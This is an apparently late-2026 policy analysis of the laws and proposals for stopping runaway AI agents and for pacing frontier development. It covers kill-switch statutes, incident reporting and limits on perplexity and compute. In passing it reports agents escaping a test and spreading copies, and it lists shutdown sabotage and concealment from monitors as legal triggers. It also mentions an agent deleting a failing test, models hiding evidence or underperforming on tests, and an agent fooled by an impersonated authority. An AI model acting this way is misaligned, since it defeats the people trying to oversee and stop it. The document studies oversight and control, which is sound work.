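| Agent runs at a known site and its operator won't stop it | Shutting down the site, including backup power | The data-centre operator, if necessary under a court order | A copy elsewhere |
| Copies of stolen or downloadable weights run in many places | Removing them host by host | Cloud providers and the machines' owners | Copies that spread faster than people remove them |
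| Capable AI has spread worldwide and resists removal | No reliable stop exists | Governments acting together | Hidden copies and the damage done by the stop itself |

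## Law: who may order a stop, and on what evidence

A data-centre manager who cuts off a paying customer on a mistaken suspicion may face a lawsuit. If the manager waits for instructions instead, someone must have the authority to give them. The law can therefore affect how long $T_{\text{decide}}$ is and whether anyone decides at all.

Perez compares laws on stopping a system by asking what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator, since anyone who sees a trapped passenger may press the button. They are much harder for an AI agent, because several firms may each control part of it, and the developer, which usually knows most about the danger, also loses most from a stop.

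### What the laws in force allow

Perez checked forty instruments against these questions, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stopping requirement: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law apply to a system while it is running. The California law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but everyone else can keep using the same system.

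Perez's count slightly understates how much of the law provides for a stop. Thirteen of the forty instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting them as one would give seven out of 28 instead of seven out of 40. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and some of these include powers to order a stop. Texas, for example, can suspend the authorisation of an unsafe driverless vehicle. But software agents seldom need an authorisation that could be suspended, so the law still has a gap for runaway AI events.

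The table compares the main provisions with the leading American proposal.

| Law | What it can stop | Who decides | What justifies the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The running system | The person overseeing it or the company using it | For the company, reason to think it presents a risk |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's availability on the market | The European Commission | The Commission's view that the measure is necessary |
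| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The running system or the service | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The running system | The developer, the provider or a state agency | A serious incident |
| China, rules on human-like AI services (2026) | The service | The provider, or a regulator after a violation | A major security threat, or a serious or uncorrected violation |
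| United States, AI Kill Switch Act (not enacted) | A model, an account or a pattern of use | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined incident that has already occurred |

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a literal kill switch. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, which the Act doesn't define. The provider must build the button, and staff at the company using the system may press it, but no public authority can press it or order anyone else to.

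A company that uses a high-risk system must also suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when staff follow the instructions. But the provider writes those instructions and holds the test results, so the company using the system may have little basis for judging the risk. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties for it, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model and is better able to stop it.

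Regulators work on a slower timescale than the freight company in the invented example, which had twelve hours. A national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act can give its operator up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. Providers have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models, the kind that most agents run on. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would suit a dangerous model that is already on sale, but they suit the July attack less well because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had never put on the market.

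Korea's law has the best trigger for a fast-moving emergency. The head of any central agency can request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an official might order a stop that the company cannot carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the government, with no dedicated staff, would work in an emergency.

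Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. The Chinese rules mainly control content, but the 2026 set, unlike the other laws, usefully requires providers to keep the relevant records when they restrict or stop a service because of a major security threat.

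None of the laws in force covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent depends on. They also don't provide for a stop at several levels at once, which may be needed if an agent is spread across several firms.

### Reports and promises in the United States

No American law written for AI lets an official halt a running system. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June relied on export controls. Executive Order 14,409, issued earlier that month on AI security, set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. It gave security tasks to several officials without naming a lead. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September, recommends controls and audits but doesn't mention halting anything.

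Two state laws require developers to report safety incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. But neither law specifies what officials should do with a report or gives them power to stop the model.

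Companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 promised to delay or withhold development or deployment if the risks were too high. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain similar promises. According to Perez, none of these documents provides for halting a model already running.

A company also decides for itself what its promise requires. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that level for hacking. It moved Astra into isolated test environments and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, but it continued development. That may well have been a sensible response to an uncertain result, but nobody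 outside the company had the authority to overrule it.

### California's "full shutdown" bill

In 2024, California's legislature tried to create a binding duty through SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model, and every modified version the developer controlled. Developers would have had to set out in advance the conditions for a shutdown, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability.

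The duty would have applied only to versions "controlled by the developer", which made it feasible but left out copies that other people had downloaded. The bill also would not have given officials an emergency power to order a shutdown.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings. The same day, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that he had signed a law expanding the state's assessment of AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties.

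On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list it among four recent American proposals of this kind. An executive order mainly directs the state's own agencies, so imposing a duty like the one in SB 1047 on developers would probably still need legislation.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

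Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the most detailed of the four, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company would also have to offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Only a few developers would meet both tests, though the Department of Homeland Security could revise the definitions.

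Those developers would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The department could order such measures after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

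- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

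The Secretary of Homeland Security would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the weights and the system's records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would check this through an audit or inspection. For companies that run their own models, these requirements would cover verification better than any law now in force.

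The trigger for the emergency power is too broad and comes too late. A programming agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished has arguably pursued an unintended goal, so officials could find a covered incident at almost any large developer. But they could not act on strong evidence that an incident was about to happen, because the power begins only once one "has occurred".

The July attack might not have counted under the bill, which excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill gives no such definition of "other structured testing".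 The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, but the printed draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI itself made the connection, which probably explains why the bill fits the attack poorly.

Even without the exclusion, the 15-day reporting deadline would have been too late. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so the report would have been due on 4 August, six days after the company shut down the last known copy. In such a case, the power would be useful mainly if the company refused to act or officials heard about the attack from someone else.

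The fines might not deter the largest companies. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, but a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day, so it might prefer to pay the fine while it contested the order. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.2 billion. However, the department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which the company would find harder to treat as a business expense.

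### Other bills and their prospects

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress meets in January. If it isn't, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be better placed to sponsor it, because Democrats will control the House and he will hold the fourth-highest post in their leadership there.

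The other two proposals on Feldgoise and colleagues' list are a House bill from Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and Senate bill 5417, which appears to be John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked in September for unanimous consent to advance the bill, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, citing the bill's risks and the need to understand such regulation better. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* (Bolt, 2026) defends his objection. Because there was no vote, it is hard to judge from this episode how much support the bill has.

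Senators in both parties doubted that any AI bill would move soon. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, according to an Associated Press report quoted in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said this two months after the Hugging Face attack, which evidently had not been enough to make Congress act.

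Congress also has to decide whether states may go further than federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing advanced AI, would originally have barred states from adding new obligations in areas such as audits and incident reporting. That version could have displaced state reporting duties without giving any federal official the power to halt a running system. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, outlined a revision that would keep state laws that protect people better than federal law does. Lieu also opposes preventing states from exceeding federal standards.

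Some bills would intervene before customers come to depend on a dangerous model. One from Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, would ban artificial superintelligence, according to Stanciuc. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sponsored by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Keeping a model off the market is easier than stopping one already in wide use. But checks before release would not have prevented the July attack, which began in the developer's own test.

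### The case for a public power

Supporters argue that nobody currently has clear authority to stop a dangerous system if its owner won't. Companies that share new models with federal agencies do so voluntarily, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A company that normally keeps its promises might break them when a stop would mean losing a stock-market listing or its lead over a rival. Perez's incident data support the claim that nobody has clear authority, although his coding rules probably exaggerate the problem. A clear legal order could also help a cloud provider that wants to cut off a customer but fears a lawsuit.

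Officials already have a lot of influence over AI companies. The government forced the June withdrawal within hours, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at its request, under protest, though only voluntary agreements backed the request. That influence is also the best argument for a statute, because informal pressure has no defined trigger, no published reasons and no route of appeal. Even Anthropic, while contesting the June order, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process.

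TechTarget reports that some companies aren't waiting for Congress and are adding provisions similar to kill switches to their contracts with AI suppliers. Such a clause can protect the customer that negotiated it, but gives that customer no control over anyone else's use of the model.

### Wrongful and political use

An official who can switch off a company's main product could use that power to punish the company or favour its competitors. The Secretary of Homeland Security is a political appointee, and the Kill Switch Act's broad trigger would make it easy to find a pretext. The June order gives some grounds for this worry, because the government never published a specific finding to justify it.

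The bill gives companies some protection against mistaken orders. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it, so a company that relied on reconsideration could lose a week of business to a mistake. Suspending every order during an appeal would be worse, because a runaway event would continue in the meantime.

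Perez proposes better limits, under which an order would identify the activity to be stopped, disrupt other users as little as possible and give reasons. It would also expire after a short period unless officials renewed it on fresh evidence. With a seven-day limit, the government would have had to justify the 19-day suspension of Fable twice more. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress, but it sets no expiry date for orders and does not require officials to publish their reasons.

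### Impostors, dependent services and copies abroad

An attacker can impersonate anyone who may order a stop, as a researcher did to fool the agent Ash. Korea's law is especially exposed because the head of any central agency can make the request. Perez recommends verifying both who issued an order and whether that person may require that particular measure. The check should run outside the agent, so that the agent can't decide whether to obey. Under the Kill Switch Act, orders would go to a company rather than directly to its machines, which would take longer but give staff a chance to spot a forgery.

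Hospitals and banks may depend on the system that officials want to stop. SB 1047 and the Kill Switch Act both address damage to critical infrastructure, and the Kill Switch Act also mentions backup systems. Existing business continuity rules don't require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to work without AI. Perez would require them to maintain a minimum service during an AI stop, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. This would be expensive, but it would make officials less afraid to order a stop.

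Safeguards do little about copies outside a government's reach. The Kill Switch Act targets companies that sell access to a hosted model, and Lieu has defended it by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The Act would not stop someone from running downloaded weights at home or on a server abroad. DW adds that it would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate.

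When the Conficker worm began spreading between computers in 2008, antivirus firms, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it. They cooperated voluntarily, without legal force. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A runaway AI system might leave such a group much less time to agree.

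### Evidence that officials can use

An official who cannot tell whether a system is dangerous can make little use of a legal power to stop it. The developer designs the tests, interprets the results and largely controls what outsiders see. Anthropic also warns in its safety policy that AI systems might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments while being able to hide evidence. It responds by demanding very high standards of evidence, which Perez considers a poor defence against a system that can tamper with that evidence.

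Evidence can also come from employees and customers. California and Connecticut now protect safety staff at advanced AI developers who report a serious danger. In the EU, a company that uses a high-risk system must report a serious incident first to the provider and then to the authorities. Perez proposes that the company report to both at once, and that regulators be required to respond to credible evidence with a reasoned decision by a fixed deadline. He also wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings.

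Moran has introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That is shorter than the Kill Switch Act's 15 days but still far too long for an event that spreads in hours. Officials are more likely to be useful in a slower emergency, when a company knows about a danger and refuses to act.

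For fast events, the law could reduce the harm an agent can do before anyone stops it. Perez suggests requiring a delay before certain actions become final. A bank could hold a large transfer for a few hours, or a storage company could keep deleted files recoverable for a week. Stopping an agent doesn't reverse a completed payment, but an employee could cancel a pending one. The delays would have to apply only to actions with serious consequences, since they would also slow down honest customers.

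### Permission to restart

Neither the Kill Switch Act nor any law in Perez's survey specifies who may allow a stopped system to resume, or on what evidence. A company under an open-ended order would have no defined way to return its product to service, and officials could keep adding conditions. Perez wants each order to state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them.

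In June the government and Anthropic had to improvise the terms for restoring Mythos and Fable. In July OpenAI alone decided when to resume its hacking tests, without realizing that its agents had been cooperating. Staff had just found an intruder that had gained administrator rights, and an outside reviewer with the power to delay the restart might have asked how it got them.

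## Proposals to pace development so that countermeasures keep up

Safeguards such as monitoring tools, laws and chips with off-switches take months or years to put in place, and AI models keep improving in the meantime. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capability grows so that safeguards can keep up. Campaigners proposed something similar in 2023, but no large developer adopted it. By the end of November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a version of pacing, though their companies disagree about what to limit.

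### How late a countermeasure arrives

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so a model can be scored without results from every benchmark. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

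If capability grows by $g$ points a year and a countermeasure takes $T$ years to build, test and write into law, capability will have risen by $g \times T$ points before the countermeasure is in place. At 14 points a year, that is 21 points for a measure that takes 18 months. On Anthropic's version of the index, GPT-4o scores 127 and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 scores 149, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A company that designed its safeguards around GPT-4o could therefore end up using them on a model like o3.

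| Growth in capability | Measure takes 6 months | Measure takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points a year | 3.5 points late | 10.5 points late |
| 14 points a year | 7 points late | 21 points late |
| 28 points a year | 14 points late | 42 points late |

Halving the growth rate helps as much as halving the preparation time. Preparing faster is usually better where possible, since it delays nothing else, but some lead times are hard to shorten. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with off-switches would not be widespread for at least five and a half years, which would make them 77 points late if the trend lasted that long.

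The trend may already be out of date. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the record GPT-6 Astra set about two months earlier. At 14 points a year, the gain would have been two to three points. Records tend to come in jumps, so two models aren't enough to establish a new rate, but their scores show no sign of a slowdown.

The index doesn't measure whether a model tries to get around its monitors or obeys a stop order, and nobody knows how many points it takes to defeat a given safeguard. Some countermeasures lose little effectiveness as models improve. A bank that holds large transfers for a few hours gets much the same protection against a model that scores 21 points higher, whereas software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of deception may not work on its successor. The lead-time argument is therefore strongest for safeguards that depend on understanding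 or outwitting the model.

### Earlier attempts to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer paused. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently as agents, and researchers would have learned little from studying them. This is a fair point about alignment research but a less convincing one about legislation, because lawmakers could have used the six months regardless of how capable the models were.

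Developers preferred if-then commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards, or a pause, if its models reach a stated level of ability. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 as the first policy of this kind, and 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments the following year. Open Philanthropy notes that people with very different expectations about AI can accept such a promise, since it doesn't restrict a company until one of its models crosses the threshold. These commitments work only if tests accurately show when a model has reached the threshold.

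Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed extending the promise to pause across the whole industry. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause the relevant work, and other developers would be told and pause theirs. They would resume only after someone had analysed the danger and put precautions in place. This would have removed the disadvantage of being the only company to stop, but developers never adopted it.

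Companies' individual promises weakened as competition grew. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its broad promise to hold back on its own in February 2026. That August, OpenAI kept developing Astra even though the model might have "Critical" hacking ability.

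By October 2025, campaigners had moved from calling for a pause to calling for a ban. That month the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. The statement included no way to enforce the ban, and most of its signatories came from outside the companies that would have to comply.

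### The employees' statement and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. According to SmarterX, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement.

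The statement calls for the means to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, without asking anyone to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This made it easy for rivals to sign, but left open when a slowdown would start and what it would limit.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September, went further and argued that developers must slow down now. His first reason is that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second is that the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He does not present this timetable as a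 calculation, and the July agents are weak evidence for one so short because they were producing little by the end.

His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR's, continuing access similar to an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
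2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Amodei expects some of this to need government help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Embedded evaluators could do considerably better than the short, restricted investigation that followed the July attack. An evaluator already in place might also have asked why the alarm of 27 June did not stop the test. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the essay.

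On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation. It proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and two limits on growth. One would pace the frontier as a whole. The other, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, would make developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days.

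If each model takes 70 days to develop once the previous one is available to help, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 84 days and cuts the pace by a sixth. A 90-day wait lengthens it to 160 days and cuts the pace by more than half. If AI shortened the development work to a week, even a 14-day wait would cut the pace by two-thirds, so a fixed wait would have the largest effect in an intelligence explosion. The actual reductions would be smaller than these figures, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

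### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposed limiting something else. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining, the first of two main stages in building a model. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

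Suppose a test text contains four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50, 25, 50 and 25 per cent before seeing each one. The model's loss, $L$, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and its perplexity is $e$ raised to that power:

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.25 + \ln 0.5 + \ln 0.25\right) \approx 1.04$$

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{1.04} \approx 2.83$$

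On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of training. The table lists the losses from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the matching perplexities, calculated here assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

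| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further transformative capabilities, not yet reached |

These differences look small but compound over a long text. Reducing the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the right token from 37 to 47 per cent. Over 100 tokens, the better model gives the actual text about ten billion times the probability that the weaker model does. But nobody could have predicted from the loss alone that a model at 0.76 would produce new mathematics, which is a problem for anyone who has to set a limit before knowing what models beyond it can do.

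Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up this idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that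 ignored the limit.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has some advantages over training compute as a basis for limiting AI development. An employee of METR, speaking personally in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), says that better use of existing computing power accounts for much of AI's recent acceleration. A limit on perplexity would catch many of these gains, which a compute cap would miss. A raw model that only predicts text is also probably less able than a finished agent to recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

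### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the losses of Anthropic's own models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Developers can shift the figure by changing how they train or test a model. A cap on pretraining would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

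His figures support the first point well. The table, from oaoage's summary, sets loss against Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below a loss of 0.90, just under GPT-4's 0.91, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit at that level would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress in that time. It would have more effect now, since OpenAI's losses have fallen steeply in 2026.

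Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of the effect. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If this applied to the leading developers, a cap would cut growth from 14 points a year to about seven at best, and capability would rise 11 points instead of 21 during the 18 months a measure might take. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer, because developers under a cap would have a strong incentive to work harder on the other stages of training.

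Kaplan's third objection is harder to test. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it can also reward cheating that produces them. The concern is plausible because the model behind most of the July attack had been through training that reinforced unwanted communication between agents. But developers are expanding reinforcement learning anyway, and a cap could cover both stages of training if developers had a way to measure the reinforcement learning stage.

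Kaplan suggests combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers of a runaway event, but they depend on tests of finished models, which may behave differently when they recognise a test. Pachocki's single number is cleaner but can miss the danger. It seems sensible to collect both kinds of measure before setting a limit on either.

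### The SAFE AI Act draft

None of these proposals is binding yet. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

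Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after the Act passes. If that includes the growth limits, the frontier would gain another 21 points at the old rate before the first limit, on top of whatever it gained while Congress debated. Lawmakers could reduce the delay by letting the regulator collect figures as soon as the Act passes, so that it would at least know the current growth rate when it set a limit.

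### What the designs would limit

The 2026 proposals are variations on a few basic designs. The table shows what each would limit and how it might be enforced.

| Design | Quantity limited | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Arithmetic operations used in training | Inspectors, with software that tracks chips | A fine or loss of access to chips, if a law provides for it |
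| Capability threshold | Dangerous abilities found in tests | Usually the developer | A pause or new safeguards, under the developer's own policy |
| Perplexity limit | Pretraining loss | The developer, on its own code | Nothing specified |
| Speed limit on automated research | How soon a new model may help build the next | Embedded evaluators | Publicity now, a penalty if Congress enacts one |
| Treaty-backed halt | Training compute and dangerous research | Governments | Prosecution at home, pressure from other parties abroad |
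| Faster defences | Nothing | Nobody | None |

A compute cap is the easiest limit to verify, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But it becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If developers could get twice as much from the same computing power each year (a rate chosen for illustration), a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of eight times as much training after three years. The Decoder reports that Anthropic therefore wants the law to move eventually from compute thresholds to capability thresholds, with a review at least once a year. Capability thresholds would regulate the right thing, but they would rely on tests that are much easier to dispute than records of electricity use.

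The most ambitious proposal is a halt that governments enforce by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Current AI applications would stay available. Governments would track AI chips and check how their owners used them, and chip licences could help with enforcement. The research ban would be much harder to verify than the training limit, because a few people can work out a better training method without a data centre. Such a method would also mean that the training limit was too high.

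Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a less absolute proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing developers to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Fourteen years would be long enough for chips with off-switches to replace most older chips, but governments would have to keep to the agreement through several changes of leadership.

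Others would rather speed up the countermeasures. OpenAI cites Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which the best models can help defenders before similar ones become widely available. Cyber-defenders were already using Mythos 5 for this when the government had it withdrawn in June. This approach needs no treaty or agreement among competitors, and it suits software flaws, which AI can find and help repair quickly. It works less well for courts, laws and hardware, whose lead times depend on people and factories. It could be combined with pacing, since slower growth at the frontier would lengthen the window.

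### Racing and antitrust

The usual objection is that a company that slows down alone will lose to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose two rival developers can each slow down or race. A developer that races alone gains 3 points and its rival loses 3, but each developer that races also adds risk that takes 2 points from both.

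| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 0 | −5 |
| You race | 1 | −4 |

Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up at −4, when both could have had 0 by slowing down. A penalty of 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does. The penalty doesn't have to be ruinous if it is likely to be imposed, but if regulators caught only one violation in three, it would have to exceed 3. This supports slowing development by law rather than relying on promises.

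An American law can't penalise a Chinese developer. Amodei partly accepts this objection. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while seeking an agreement with China. The United States could still slow down moderately on its own without losing an existing lead. If American developers were six months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of that lead, whereas a one-year pause would put them behind. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a start, though far less than a treaty.

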